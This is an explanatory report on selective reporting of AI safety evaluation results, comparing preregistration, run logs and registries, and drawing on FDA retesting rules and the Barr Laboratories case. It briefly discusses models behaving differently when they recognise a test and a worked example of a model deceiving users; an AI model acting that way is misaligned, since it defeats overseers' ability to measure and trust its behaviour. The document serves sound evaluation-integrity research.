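| | The released version reliably refuses | The released version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability without safeguards** | Probably safe, even if anyone can download the model | May be safe now, but a more capable model will need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous ability without safeguards** | May be safe to offer online, if the company protects the model from theft and tampering | Needs stronger safety measures before any release |

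Tests by Bowen and colleagues show how compliance rates alone can mislead. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 had similar scores, 70–75%, on multiple-choice questions about dangerous chemistry. But when the team rewrote some of the questions as open requests, GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with 10–15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had compliance rates similar to o1's, but scored only 55% and 45% on the multiple-choice questions. The compliance test used just 39 requests, and the team presents the results as an illustration. They had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions that seldom triggered a refusal.

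In early 2025 companies rarely published results for a model both with and without safeguards, though OpenAI did for o1. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported tests of dangerous abilities only with safeguards, even though customers could easily remove them by using its cloud service to retrain the model on any data they chose. Anthropic reported tests on a "low-refusal" version without stating how often it refused, and gave no results for the version with safeguards. Anthropic's September 2026 card is clearer about which version each result comes from.

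One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. For example, if a model has no dangerous abilities, it hardly matters whether it refuses dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal tests still show whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable model. The objection is reasonable for a single release decision, but accepting it lets the developer pick whichever argument its results support and leave out the test that went badly.

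### When the highest result is the right one to report

Reporting only the most extreme result is sometimes appropriate. A claim that a model cannot help someone break into a computer network covers every method that person might use, so one success with better tools or more time disproves it, however many weaker attempts failed. A developer that wants to know the worst a model could do should therefore try many forms of elicitation and report the strongest result. It would mislead readers if it stopped early, or if it published a weak attempt and left out a stronger one.

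In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), a team largely from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave models between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. On the tests outside cybersecurity, this was ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. Larger budgets substantially improved results on several tests, including the cybersecurity ones, and newer models reached higher scores with them. A test with a budget that was adequate for an older model may therefore understate what its successor can do.

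A larger token budget does not always raise a model's success rate. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports on a model that hit its token limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but barely improved with a much larger budget. A developer cannot assume that more tokens won't help without testing it, however. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) estimates the effect of smaller budgets by replaying finished Cybench runs with lower limits. DeepSeek v4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget, but its original runs had a low cap, so they could not show how it would have done with more.

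Reporting the strongest result is sound only if the success is real. The highest of many noisy success rates is partly luck, so it needs a confirmatory run. The developer should also not choose a judge just because it flags the most outputs, since false alarms are not evidence of what a model can do. Hacking exercises largely avoid this problem because software can check whether the model found a hidden piece of text.

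The number of runs in a registry would therefore mean different things for different tests. A reader should be suspicious of a low harmful-output rate reported after twenty runs. If the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, twenty serious and varied attempts to elicit it would be reassuring, but one short attempt would not.

### One model, six results

An invented example shows how the judge and the elicitation combine. Suppose that testers send a model the same harmful requests in three ways and score one answer per request. The true share of harmful answers is 4% for plain requests to the released version, 20% when a skilled attacker rewrites them, and 60% when the testers remove the safeguards and add tools. The lenient judge catches 60% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The strict judge catches 95% and wrongly flags 10%. The formula above then gives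 these average results:

| Elicitation effort | True rate | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, released version | 4% | 3.4% | 13.4% |
| Skilled attack, released version | 20% | 12.8% | 27.0% |
| Safeguards removed, tools added | 60% | 36.4% | 61.0% |

The developer could publish anything from 3.4% to 61.0% without inventing a number. Which figure a reader needs depends on the claim:

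| Safety claim | Figure to look for |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users seldom get harmful answers | 13.4%, plus a human check of the flagged answers |
| The safeguards withstand skilled attackers | 27.0%, plus a human check of the flagged answers |
| The model lacks the dangerous ability | 61.0%, plus an expert check of whether the answers would work |
| The safeguards prevent much of the harm | 27.0% compared with 61.0%, from the same judge |

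The strict judge is the better starting point for all four claims because it misses few harmful answers, so a low rate from it is more convincing. But it can be unfair to the developer. It flags 13.4% of answers to plain requests as harmful, and people would confirm only 3.8 percentage points of that, which is under a 5% limit. For the third claim, experts also need to check whether the answers are correct, because the human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked.

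If the developer published each judge's error rates, a reader could recover the true rate from either column:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{t - f}$$

For plain requests and the strict judge, this gives (13.4 − 10) / (95 − 10), or 4%. The example assumes that a judge has the same error rates at all three levels of effort. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that accuracy varied with both the attack and the model, so a developer would need human verdicts for each row.

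### Possible and proven selection

These studies show that a developer could get a flattering safety result by choosing among judges and settings. None of them documents a developer that ran a safety evaluation in several ways and hid the less favourable results. The researchers varied the configurations to see how the results would change. A company that always uses the same judge and settings might never see the results that other choices would give.

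Bowen and colleagues come closest to describing a real case when they criticise companies for "selective reporting" of results from before or after safety measures. But they relied on what companies had published, so they could not determine whether an unreported test had been run. Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena is better documented, but it concerned general usefulness, and the site's rules allowed it.

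The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that developers do not report their safety results selectively, since their reports would not reveal the selection. Proving a case would require the unpublished results, with their dates and configurations, from the developer's own records or from someone who had seen them.

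## Preregistration, complete logs and published results compared

Evidence of selective reporting would have to come from records, which developers could start keeping before anyone suspects them. Proposals to "register" evaluations differ in whether developers would record the plan of a test, the fact that it exists, every run, or every result. A developer could keep any one of these records honestly and still choose which results to report.

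### Four kinds of record

A preregistered plan, deposited before anyone knows the results, names the model version, the prompts, the measure and the score that will count as a pass. Psychologists took up preregistration after a project published in 2015 repeated earlier studies. Vaccaro recounts that 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Readers can compare a developer's report with its plan, so the developer cannot change the judge model or relax the passing score unnoticed after a bad result. The plan does not show how many times the developer carried it out, or what the developer tried before writing it.

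A list of tests contains much less than a complete log. Each entry records only that a developer has tested, or is about to test, a certain model for a certain danger. If no result appears, readers know to ask for one. With such a list, SemiAnalysis could have identified which of the 813 Chinese models without any safety disclosure had been tested privately. But the list would not show repeated runs, because twenty runs of one test would still make a single entry.

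A log of every run records the configuration and outcome of all twenty, including those that crashed, but not what the developer intended. If the runs differ in their prompts or judge models, the developer can choose a score after seeing them all and then find a plausible reason for the choice.

Publishing every result gives readers the numbers, so they can average runs with the same configuration, which removes the gain from picking the best one. But they have to trust that the set is complete, because they can't tell from the published results whether any are missing. Runs that staff abandoned halfway may have no result to publish.

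| What goes on record | What a reader of the record could detect | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, before the run | A change of measure, judge or pass mark after a bad score | Repeats of the planned run, and any search before the plan |
| The existence of each test | A test that never reaches the report | Picking among the runs of a listed test |
| Every run | The best of many runs reported as if it were the only one | A measure or exclusion chosen after seeing the scores |
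| Every result | A published summary that flatters the scores behind it | Results left out, and a measure chosen afterwards |

### Where each record fails alone

A developer could deposit ten plans for testing the same model, follow each of them exactly, and report only the one that passed. In the earlier worked example, where the true harmful-output rate is 8% and the limit is 5%, at least one of ten independent runs passes 51% of the time. The published report would match its plan, and whether anyone noticed the other nine would depend on the registry. The Open Science Framework, a repository that many scientists use, lets researchers keep a plan hidden until they decide to release it, as Carro and colleagues note. If the registry listed all ten titles publicly, readers would know enough to ask about the other nine.

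A complete log without a plan fails in a different way, because it doesn't show when the developer decided which results to count. For example, a run might have 200 requests, 50 of them for copyrighted text. The model gives harmful answers to 20 of those 50 and to 6 of the other 150, a rate of 13%. If the developer decides that copyright is not a safety matter and drops those requests, the rate falls to 4%, which is under the limit. Many people would agree with the exclusion, but even a complete and accurate log wouldn't show whether the developer held that view before it saw the scores.

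A plan written after undisclosed pilot runs is harder to assess, because the pilots may do no harm. If a developer tries ten prompts, chooses the best one, deposits the plan and tests once on new requests, the new requests remove any advantage the prompt had by chance, but not a real bias in the configuration, such as lenient wording in the judge's instructions. A developer that had compared Zhang's 12 wordings could preregister the most favourable one, expect a low rate again from a fresh run, and report it with the credibility of a preregistered result.

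Pilots matter even more when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model might break into a test network during a pilot in which it has a certain tool. If the developer then registered and ran a test without that tool, and the model failed, the result would be genuine but irrelevant, because the developer already knew that the model could break in.

At present, results are most often published without the number of attempts, so readers cannot correct for selective reporting. A preregistered plan would help them only if it included the number of runs and someone could check that there were no more.

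### PREP-Eval

PREP-Eval, by Carro and colleagues, is the most detailed protocol for preregistering AI evaluations. It has six phases, and the third and sixth each end with a registration step.

| Phase | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose of the evaluation, what it targets and what would count as success |
| 2. Evaluation design | Choose and justify the methods, and specify the analysis |
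| 3. Project plan | Write the plan, circulate it for comment and **deposit it in a time-stamped repository** |
| 4. Data collection | Set up the test, carry out pilots, then collect the full data |
| 5. Data analysis | Carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions, explain every departure from the plan and **deposit the final report** |

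The team runs pilots after depositing the first version of its plan. It therefore writes down what it wants to find out before seeing any output from the test, then documents any changes the pilots lead to. Departures from the plan are acceptable if the team explains them. A team can also make a quick first pass through the planning phases, register, collect comments and revise.

Evaluators can make the deposit public or show it only to a review board or a secure third party, depending on how sensitive the test is. Carro and colleagues argue that public deposit also makes it harder for a team to register a "plan" for a study it has already secretly finished, because if reviewers ask for even minor changes, the finished study no longer fits the plan. This works only if someone reads the plan before the stated start of the test and has the power to insist on changes.

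The protocol also suggests that developers could state in advance which tests they will use to track a model's progress during training and which they will keep for the final version. Repeated runs of the progress tests would then be expected and harmless, because no safety claim would depend on them.

The two deposits are still not a complete log of runs. If a team ran its registered test four times and reported only the last run, it would have to disclose that as a departure from the plan, but if it didn't, nothing in the repository would show the earlier runs. Carro and colleagues also advise against using the protocol for work on very short timelines, pure exploration, and routine evaluations whose methods and decision rules are already standard. They doubt that it can cover everything a large company does for a new flagship model. Much of a developer's safety testing is hurried or routine,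 so the protocol fits best where outsiders need to rely on the result, as in an audit. The protocol also has no track record. The paper illustrates it with five existing studies and a hypothetical one, and leaves open who would maintain a repository.

Some evaluators already preregister. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it did so to speed up its work while maintaining quality. The institute tests other organisations' models, so it has less to gain from a flattering score than a developer has.

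### Vaccaro's template and the cheapness objection

Vaccaro wrote a preregistration template for behavioural experiments on AI agents, such as the study of anchoring described earlier. The choices it covers are much the same as those in safety tests, though it was not made for them. Researchers state the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings and the limits on time and retries. If a judge model will score the answers, they also state its version and instructions. They must say in advance how they will treat refusals, since dropping a refused question, asking it again or counting it as an answer can each lead to a different score.

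The template's most useful addition is a history of the pilots, in which researchers disclose how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped what they now expect to find. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tried fifteen prompts before settling on one. That may be ordinary development work, but readers should know about it, because the researcher may have chosen the fifteenth prompt for giving the expected answer.

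A plan can also have stages. Researchers may state that they will give a model more context if it answers fewer than 20% of pilot questions correctly, and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it answers more than 90% correctly. Such a plan would suit safety tests that need adjusting. OpenAI, for example, could have declared beforehand that it would revise its simulated message board until an older model followed the planted instructions in, say, half of the samples, and then test the new model once.

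Vaccaro answers six objections. The most serious comes from the economist John Horton and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that preregistration makes sense for traditional experiments because those are expensive. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers who can try another configuration for pennies are more likely to keep going until one works. Preregistration discourages this, as expense used to do. Vaccaro also points to meta-analyses, which combine the results of existing studies. Reanalysing published data costs almost nothing, yet many researchers now endorse registering meta-analyses in advance.

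Vaccaro is right about the temptation to report selectively but overstates how much preregistration hinders it. A psychologist who has not yet recruited anyone cannot know how the participants will respond, but someone with access to a model can run the whole experiment today and deposit the plan tomorrow. The plan's time stamp does not show whether its author already knew the results. The template therefore relies on the pilot history and on a signed statement that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie in both, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier. Lying would be riskier still if the researcher's account had to match a log that software writes as each run starts.

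Being able to repeat cheap experiments gives only limited protection against selective reporting. Vaccaro considers the argument that publishing the code is safeguard enough. Shared code lets others reproduce what the researchers reported, but not what they tried and abandoned, and it leaves busy reviewers to look for the problem. The argument is weaker still for safety tests, because outsiders seldom have access to a model without its safeguards or to the developer's private test questions, and tests that give a model a very large token budget are expensive.

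Two other objections apply to safety testing. The first is that committing to a plan could discourage the free exploration that turns up surprising behaviour. Vaccaro answers that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the findings as exploratory. This matters especially when a developer finds an unexpected dangerous behaviour, which is worth reporting whether or not a plan mentioned it. The second objection is that any single registered configuration is arbitrary. Researchers can respond by registering a set of configurations and a rule for combining the results, such as taking the worst. A developer could commit to all 12 of Zhang's judge wordings and publish the range.

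### Saying beforehand what would change the conclusion

A developer can report a score accurately and still interpret it to suit itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)* addresses this with a criterion on what would have falsified a model report's conclusions. At a minimum, the report must describe results that could have significantly changed those conclusions. For full credit, it must also state whether the developer registered these conditions in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

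The standard includes a sample answer from a fictional company. Before testing, the company told the British and American government institutes that it would raise the model's risk tier if at least three of five conditions held. One condition was that testers got past the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts, and another was that the model improved novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. Having committed to this in advance, the company could not easily explain away results that met three of the conditions.

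A commitment of this kind would have helped with Mythos 5.1's score for online manipulation, which Anthropic set aside as inconclusive partly because the test appeared saturated. That judgement may well be correct. If Anthropic had deposited a rule for recognising a saturated test beforehand, readers could be sure that it did not see the score first and then look for a reason to set it aside.

As the criterion is worded, though, a report need only state whether the developer preregistered, so it could apparently earn full credit by stating that the developer did not. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also calls for the number of runs, but only those included in the reported statistic. A developer that carried out twenty runs and published one could truthfully write "one run". A separate criterion, included partly to prevent cherry-picking, calls for results under importantly different test conditions, such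 as other safeguards or tools, or a statement that the developer did not test any. Readers would still have only the developer's own account, with no record to check it against.

Official guidance concentrates on documenting the test itself. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* summarises advice for outside evaluators, to which Australia's AI safety institute contributed. The advice is to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods used. A good log entry contains these details, but they protect against selective reporting only if evaluators log every run, including those they would prefer not to report.

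Experts have not yet agreed on a standard set of records. *Evaluation Cards* sorts recommendations from the literature in preparation for a Delphi process, in which a panel of experts answers several rounds of questions and can revise its answers between rounds. The paper describes the sorted list as material for that panel, not a finished standard.

### Registers of claims and of research

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) suggests a registry of safety claims rather than evaluation runs. Each safety claim in a model report would get its own identifier, linked to the property measured, the scoring method, the evidence and any limits an auditor had placed on the claim. If a later audit weakened the claim, the entry would change without anyone having to rewrite the report.

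This registry has one entry per claim rather than per run, so a claim based on the best of twenty runs could have the same entry as a claim based on the only run. The accompanying audit procedure offers more protection, since auditors are supposed to report excluded cases and fix the threshold in advance. But Vishwarupe and colleagues are mainly concerned that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. They cite Anthropic's finding of internal signs of such recognition in about 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

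In one worked example, a model deceives its users in 5% of test cases, which is below the limit of 10%. If the model is 20 percentage points less likely to deceive when it detects a test, the rate in ordinary use is 25%. The safety claim would then be false even if every record of the test were complete and accurate. To discover this, auditors would have to repeat the test under conditions that resemble ordinary use.

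In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher sketched a database for the research community. Researchers would submit their plans to a journal that promised to publish the results whatever they were. This should reveal which ideas had already failed and spare others from trying them again. Scher nevertheless concluded that the database did not seem a very good idea, given its cost and chances of success. It would take up skilled reviewers' time, would not cover private work, and would become useful only if many researchers joined. Scher preferred cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

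Some of these doubts matter less for developers' own tests, because a developer does not need to persuade a scattered community to take part, and a log entry is much shorter than a paper. But one that applies in full is Scher's point that readers learn almost nothing from a failed experiment unless they believe that competent people carried it out. A log of twenty failed attempts to elicit hacking ability has the same weakness if its entries do not show how hard the testers tried. Scher also notes that if researchers register an experiment and then withhold the result as too dangerous, readers can learn something from its absence.

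### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

The main weakness of preregistration in AI is that a tester can try everything on the model before writing the plan. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers develop their method on current models, register it with a list of eligible future models, and then use the first eligible one to be released. Researchers outside the company that makes a model cannot run it before its release, so they cannot tune their prompts on it in advance to get the answer they want. Prompts tuned to an older model may not work on the new one.

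The team tested this on two tasks where it knew the correct answer. In one, models classified 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a human or an AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before AI tools for writing them were widely available, so any finding of AI-written reviews would be wrong. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. No one had tried to change what these people ate, and the later day had fewer calories about half the time. A dishonest researcher might want to show that this happened more often, to suggest that a diet had worked.

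Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on 14 models. They counted a configuration as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the later day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. They registered their plan on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and they later tested five more releases.

| | Manipulations that worked on one model | Of these, failed on the next model |
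|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries, all models | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Both tasks, from the last model before registration to Grok 4.20 | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The protection held up fairly well against a researcher who chose configurations strategically. When the team registered the configuration with the strongest effect on the current model, or the one that had worked most often on the models up to then, at least 60% of the manipulations still failed. When all the models came from one company, at least 50% failed, though those samples were small. The method also did not hide real effects. When the team added a true difference to the diary data, the next model detected it about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. A researcher who registered on a random day in the study period would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next eligible model.

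It is less clear how much of the benefit came from using a new model. The bar for the diaries was low, since someone guessing by coin toss would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. In the published results, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) reached it, and 12 of those 44 (27%) reached it again on the next model. A configuration that had worked once was therefore hardly more likely than any other to work again, which suggests that most of these manipulations succeeded by luck. Testing them on new diaries with the same model might have exposed this just as well. For the peer reviews, by contrast, 12% of all combinations reached the bar, but 26% of those that had just done so reached it again on the next model, so some configurations kept part of their effect.

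A developer cannot simply copy the method, because it can run its own model long before anyone else and has the strongest motive to search for a favourable configuration. Waiting for the next model would not help, because the public needs to know whether this one is safe. The developer can register the test before it finishes training the final version, which rules out searching on the exact model it will release. But earlier snapshots may closely resemble that model, and a configuration that raises their scores will probably raise its scores too. An outside tester with unseen questions offers better protection against luck, and one who also chooses the judge and the settings protects against a favourable configuration.

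### The combination that selective reporting calls for

Developers can report selectively by choosing among runs, measures or analyses, so no single record can rule out selective reporting. A complete log shows which runs took place, and a preregistered plan fixes the measure, the analysis, the rule for passing and the run that will count. The developer then has to report that run whatever the result, and someone else has to be able to check the report against the log and the plan.

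Outsiders can check a claim about a rate, such as how often ordinary users get harmful answers, mainly from the preregistered plan and the run it names. They need the log to confirm that there was only one such run, or to see why the developer set another aside. Earlier runs matter less, as long as the counted run uses new requests and a configuration that outsiders consider fair. If they might dispute the configuration, they also need to see the results from the alternatives.

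The complete log matters more than the preregistered plan when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A single success in a pilot can disprove the claim if testers can repeat it, so the developer should not be able to dismiss that success by registering a weaker test afterwards. Testers can still use the plan to define success and to state how much effort they will make before concluding that the model cannot do the task.

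Neither claim requires the developer to publish every result. An auditor could examine the full log in confidence while the public sees the plan, the counted result and a short account of the rest. For the 8% model, that account might list 14 pilot runs with rates from 3% to 19%, then the deposit of the plan, then one run of 1,000 new requests, which gave 7.9% and exceeded the 5% limit. A public list of tests would add a modest check, because readers could see whether a whole test was missing. It would be the easiest of the four records to introduce, but on its own it would also be the easiest for a developer to satisfy while still reporting only the best of twenty runs.

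## Which runs must be recorded and when a failed run may be set aside

A developer that promises to log all its runs can still leave some out by deciding they don't count as runs. If crashed runs don't count, for example, staff have a reason to crash one that is going badly.

### What counts as a run

A developer could log every run that finishes, every run it means to report, or every run that starts. Six awkward cases separate these definitions:

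| Case | Finished runs | Runs meant for the report | Every start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server fails after 3% of the items | Missing | Logged | Logged |
| Staff stop a run after seeing interim scores | Missing | Depends on what staff say they meant | Logged |
| A second judge model rescores saved outputs | Unclear | Depends on what staff say they meant | Needs a separate rule |
| Someone checks a prompt on five items | Logged | Missing | Logged |
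| Software tests every training checkpoint | Logged, perhaps thousands | Mostly missing | Logged, perhaps thousands |
| A contractor runs the test | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear unless the definition names contractors |

Logging only finished runs leaves the worst gap. In the earlier worked example, where the limit is 5%, a run of 200 requests has failed as soon as it produces an eleventh harmful output. Staff watching the scores could stop every failing run at that point, and the log would contain only passes. Logging only runs meant for the report is little better, because staff can decide after a bad score that the run was only an experiment.

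A recordable run begins when a person or a scheduled program sends the first item of a safety test to a model within the registry's scope, in order to score the output. It still counts if it never finishes, regardless of its purpose or who carries it out for the developer.

Under this definition the crash is easy to handle because software logs the start and staff add the cause. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a study of when a Claude model accepts false claims, describes two runs that stopped after three failed connections in a row. The researchers closed both runs, kept the records and registered replacements with new random seeds, but only after confirming the fault outside the experiment. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly expects drug laboratories to log, investigate and justify aborted tests, according to its guidance on manufacturing records,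 *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018).

Rescoring produces no new outputs, so the new score should go into the original run's entry, next to the old one. Someone who tried Zhang's 12 wordings of the judge's instructions on one set of outputs would have one run with 12 scores. The FDA likewise requires laboratories that reprocess data from a chemical analysis to keep each result.

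A five-item check provides little information about a model, since one with a true harmful-output rate of 8% has a 66% chance of giving no harmful answers. But forty such checks add up to a full run. Developers can log them with little effort by having software fill in the entries, provided that staff label each run as a pilot before it starts. *VeriEvolve* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, keeps its development and diagnostic runs but does not pool them with the main results. The FDA goes further because some laboratories have used trial runs of their instruments on real samples to disguise repeated testing until they got a passing result. If a laboratory must use a real sample in a trial run, the sample has to come from a different batch. A developer could similarly try out its prompts on an older model or on items that are not in the test.

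Automatic tests of checkpoints could fill a registry with thousands of entries that nobody reads. One entry could cover a whole series of tests if it gives the testing schedule and links to a file with every score. A checkpoint would need its own entry once the developer considers releasing it or cites its result. The series should still be recorded because a developer may choose which checkpoint to release partly by its safety score, and the chosen checkpoint's score would then be partly due to luck.

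The registry should also include contractors' runs. Otherwise, a developer could commission five laboratories and cite only the most favourable result. The FDA treats contract laboratories as extensions of the manufacturer. *Tentamus India Private Limited* (2026), an FDA warning letter, describes a laboratory that first reported too many microbes to count in a sample and later reissued the report with a passing figure, without documents to justify the change. The laboratory replied that its customer had told it not to investigate because the test was "for informational purposes only". The FDA did not accept this explanation. Similarly, labelling an AI evaluation "exploratory" should not exempt it from being recorded. Runs by outsiders who test a public model on their own initiative should be treated differently, because the developer may not know about them.

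### The least an entry must contain

Six fields are enough to expose most selection among runs:

| Field | What it lets a reader notice |
|---|---|
| Scope: the safety claim or test the run belongs to, and whether it is a pilot | Failed runs that staff relabelled as pilots |
| Identifiers for the model version and configuration | A favourable result from a different model, prompt or judge |
| Start time | Earlier attempts, and plans written after the results |
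| Reason for ending | Runs that staff stopped because of the scores |
| Result, with the number of items planned and scored | Missing items, and better or worse results elsewhere |
| Whether the developer reported the run, and why | Results left out without a good reason |

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a practical guide, recommends creating the record when a run is launched and completing it afterwards. The first three fields would then exist before anyone knew the score. The idea of recording item counts comes from *JudgeArena* (2026), a system that uses judge models to compare other models. There, a mismatch between the items supplied and the items scored is a sign that the run was interrupted or filtered.

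The configuration identifier can be a hash, which is a short code computed from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026), a study of AI characters, uses separate hashes for its materials, prompts and settings. A reader can compare the prompt hashes to check whether two runs used the same prompts, without seeing the prompts. Hashes do not show how much two configurations differ, so an auditor who suspects a lenient judge would still need the underlying files.

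Developers could build on the shared format that Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Every Eval Ever*. Each record describes one run, including who ran it, which model and settings they used, and how they scored it. The project's public collection covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each run gets its own identifier, so repeated and conflicting results stay visible. For instance, the collection includes scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same LLaMA model on the same knowledge test, produced with different testing software. Nobody can rewrite a record once the project has accepted it, and corrections go in separately. But contributors supply results that already exist in papers, leaderboards and logs, and they can leave out most details. A registry would need to add compulsory fields for why the run ended and whether the developer decided to report it.

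Some researchers already explain the runs they do not rely on. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), a test of robot-control models, gives failed, partial and unresolved runs an explicit status instead of deleting them, and includes a run in its main tables only if the raw log exists and the number of trials matches the protocol. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) number their experiments on systems that direct each request to the safest model, and list the experiments that predate a correction to their method. Both teams kept these records voluntarily, and neither had a product launch that depended on the result.

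### What Barr Laboratories did with failing results

Drug manufacturers have dealt for longer with the question of when a tester may set a bad result aside. Before selling a batch, a manufacturer tests samples against a specification, such as 90–110% of the labelled amount of the active ingredient. If a result falls outside that range, the manufacturer may be tempted to retest until one falls inside it and ignore the failures. Regulators call this practice "testing into compliance".

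The leading case concerns Barr Laboratories, a drug manufacturer that the US government sued in 1992 after several critical inspections. Judge Wolin (1993), in *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc*, found that Barr used to discard failing results once a retest passed, and that its investigations of the causes had been rare or undocumented. By the time of the hearing, Barr had improved its procedure. It looked for a laboratory error first, and if it found none, two more analysts tested the same sample. If both of their results passed, Barr averaged all three and released the batch if the average also passed.

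Wolin rejected even this later procedure for chemical tests, because two passes do not show that the failure was wrong. But he also rejected the government's position that any failing result condemns a batch unless the laboratory can invalidate it. He noted that under that rule, one bad tablet in a million would condemn a batch. He required firms to investigate before any retest and to fix in advance the point at which they would stop testing and judge the batch. A firm that used its past batches to show that a manufacturing process was reliable had to include every failing result it could not trace to an error and explain every gap in the series.

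The government asked for the recall of 15 batches, and Wolin ordered 12 recalled. In one of these, a batch of aspirin with codeine, one of the first ten tablets tested contained only 64.8% of the intended codeine, below the 75% minimum for any tablet. Barr tested fifty more, all of which passed, and released the batch. Wolin ordered its recall because the product had a history of uneven tablets and nothing suggested that the first ten were unrepresentative. He let a batch of another drug, propylthiouracil, stay on sale despite its initial failure. Barr had documented the analyst's suspected errors in that test and repeated it with the correct reference standards.

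The judgment was a preliminary injunction by one district court. The FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Pharmaceutical Quality Control Laboratories* (1993) recommended the judgment to inspectors as an excellent guide to retesting, but warned that it was not binding precedent.

### The FDA's procedure

The FDA's current guidance is *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), a light revision of guidance from 2006. It is not binding, but it explains binding regulations, including the duties to investigate failures and keep complete test data.

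The laboratory first checks whether it made an error. The analyst keeps the prepared samples, and a supervisor reviews the method, raw data, calculations and instruments. If they find clear evidence of an error, they invalidate the result and replace it with one from a retest. The FDA expects such errors to be rare, and it tells analysts not to finish a test they already expect to invalidate just to see the result.

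If the laboratory finds no error, the investigation widens to the factory. The firm may also retest the original sample, often with a second analyst, but it must set the maximum number of retests in a written procedure in advance and may not change that number in response to the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the maximum number of retests, the firm must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

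A drug manufacturer also may not average a failing result with passing retests to get a pass. The FDA gives the example of a drug with a lower strength limit of 90% that first tests at 89% and then at 90% and 91%. The average of 90% passes, but the two retests tend to confirm that the drug is too weak. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but they suggest that the measurements are unreliable. The people who decide on the batch therefore need each individual result.

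Finally, even when the firm has good grounds to invalidate a result, it keeps the original figure in the batch record, together with the report that justifies setting it aside. An unexplained failure does not always block release. In another of the FDA's examples, a first result of 89.5% is followed by seven retests between 98.8% and 99.1%, and the factory's records and all other tests are normal. The firm might reasonably conclude that the first result was wrong, but it has to weigh that result openly.

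Three decades after the judgment, some laboratories still test into compliance. The FDA's *Auriga Research Pvt. Ltd* (2026), another warning letter, describes a sample that failed its first test, a follow-up test and two repeats. The laboratory then changed an instrument and reported a pass, blaming the earlier failures on a faulty electrode without scientific justification. The rule did not prevent this, but inspectors could see the sequence from the laboratory's investigation file.

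### Did the judge misuse statistics?

BioPharm International's *A History of the OOS Problem* (2007) argues that both the judgment and the FDA's guidance misunderstand random variation. If a manufacturer sets its limits two standard deviations on either side of the average, about 5% of results will fall outside them even when nothing is wrong. The sensible response is to repeat the test, calculating the number of repeats from how much its results normally vary.

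In a footnote based on an inspector's testimony, Judge Wolin wrote that three passes out of four or five out of six would not be enough to overcome a failure, "but possibly 7 of 8". He left the number to scientific judgement and rejected inflexible rules. The article's best-known complaint is that he demanded seven passes to overcome one failure, a number "completely without scientific foundation". That overstates the judgment, although some companies did adopt a seven-pass rule.

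A fixed number of repeats would work badly for AI evaluations. A model with a true harmful-output rate of 4% meets the 5% limit, but it would pass seven runs of 200 requests in a row only about 25% of the time. With 1,000 requests per run, it would pass all seven about 70% of the time. The number of repeats should therefore depend on the size of the runs.

BioPharm International also objects that the ban on retesting before an investigation makes extra work and gives laboratories a reason to blame their own errors. There is some support for this worry in *Rhyz Analytical Labs* (2025), where the FDA criticised a Utah laboratory for accepting "unknown laboratory error" as the cause in at least five investigations. Investigating before retesting still has one advantage for AI evaluations, because if testers decide whether to set aside the first run before they see the second score, that score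 can't influence the decision.

The criticism is strongest on averages. A harmful-output rate is itself an average, and pooling all valid runs, including those with bad results, gives the best estimate of it. Wolin accepted averages for some purposes, but not for checking whether tablets were alike. AI evaluations need the same distinction. Four harmful outputs in 200 is a rate of 2%, but if three of them came from the ten requests about biological weapons, the rate for those requests is 30%.

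### A procedure for evaluation runs

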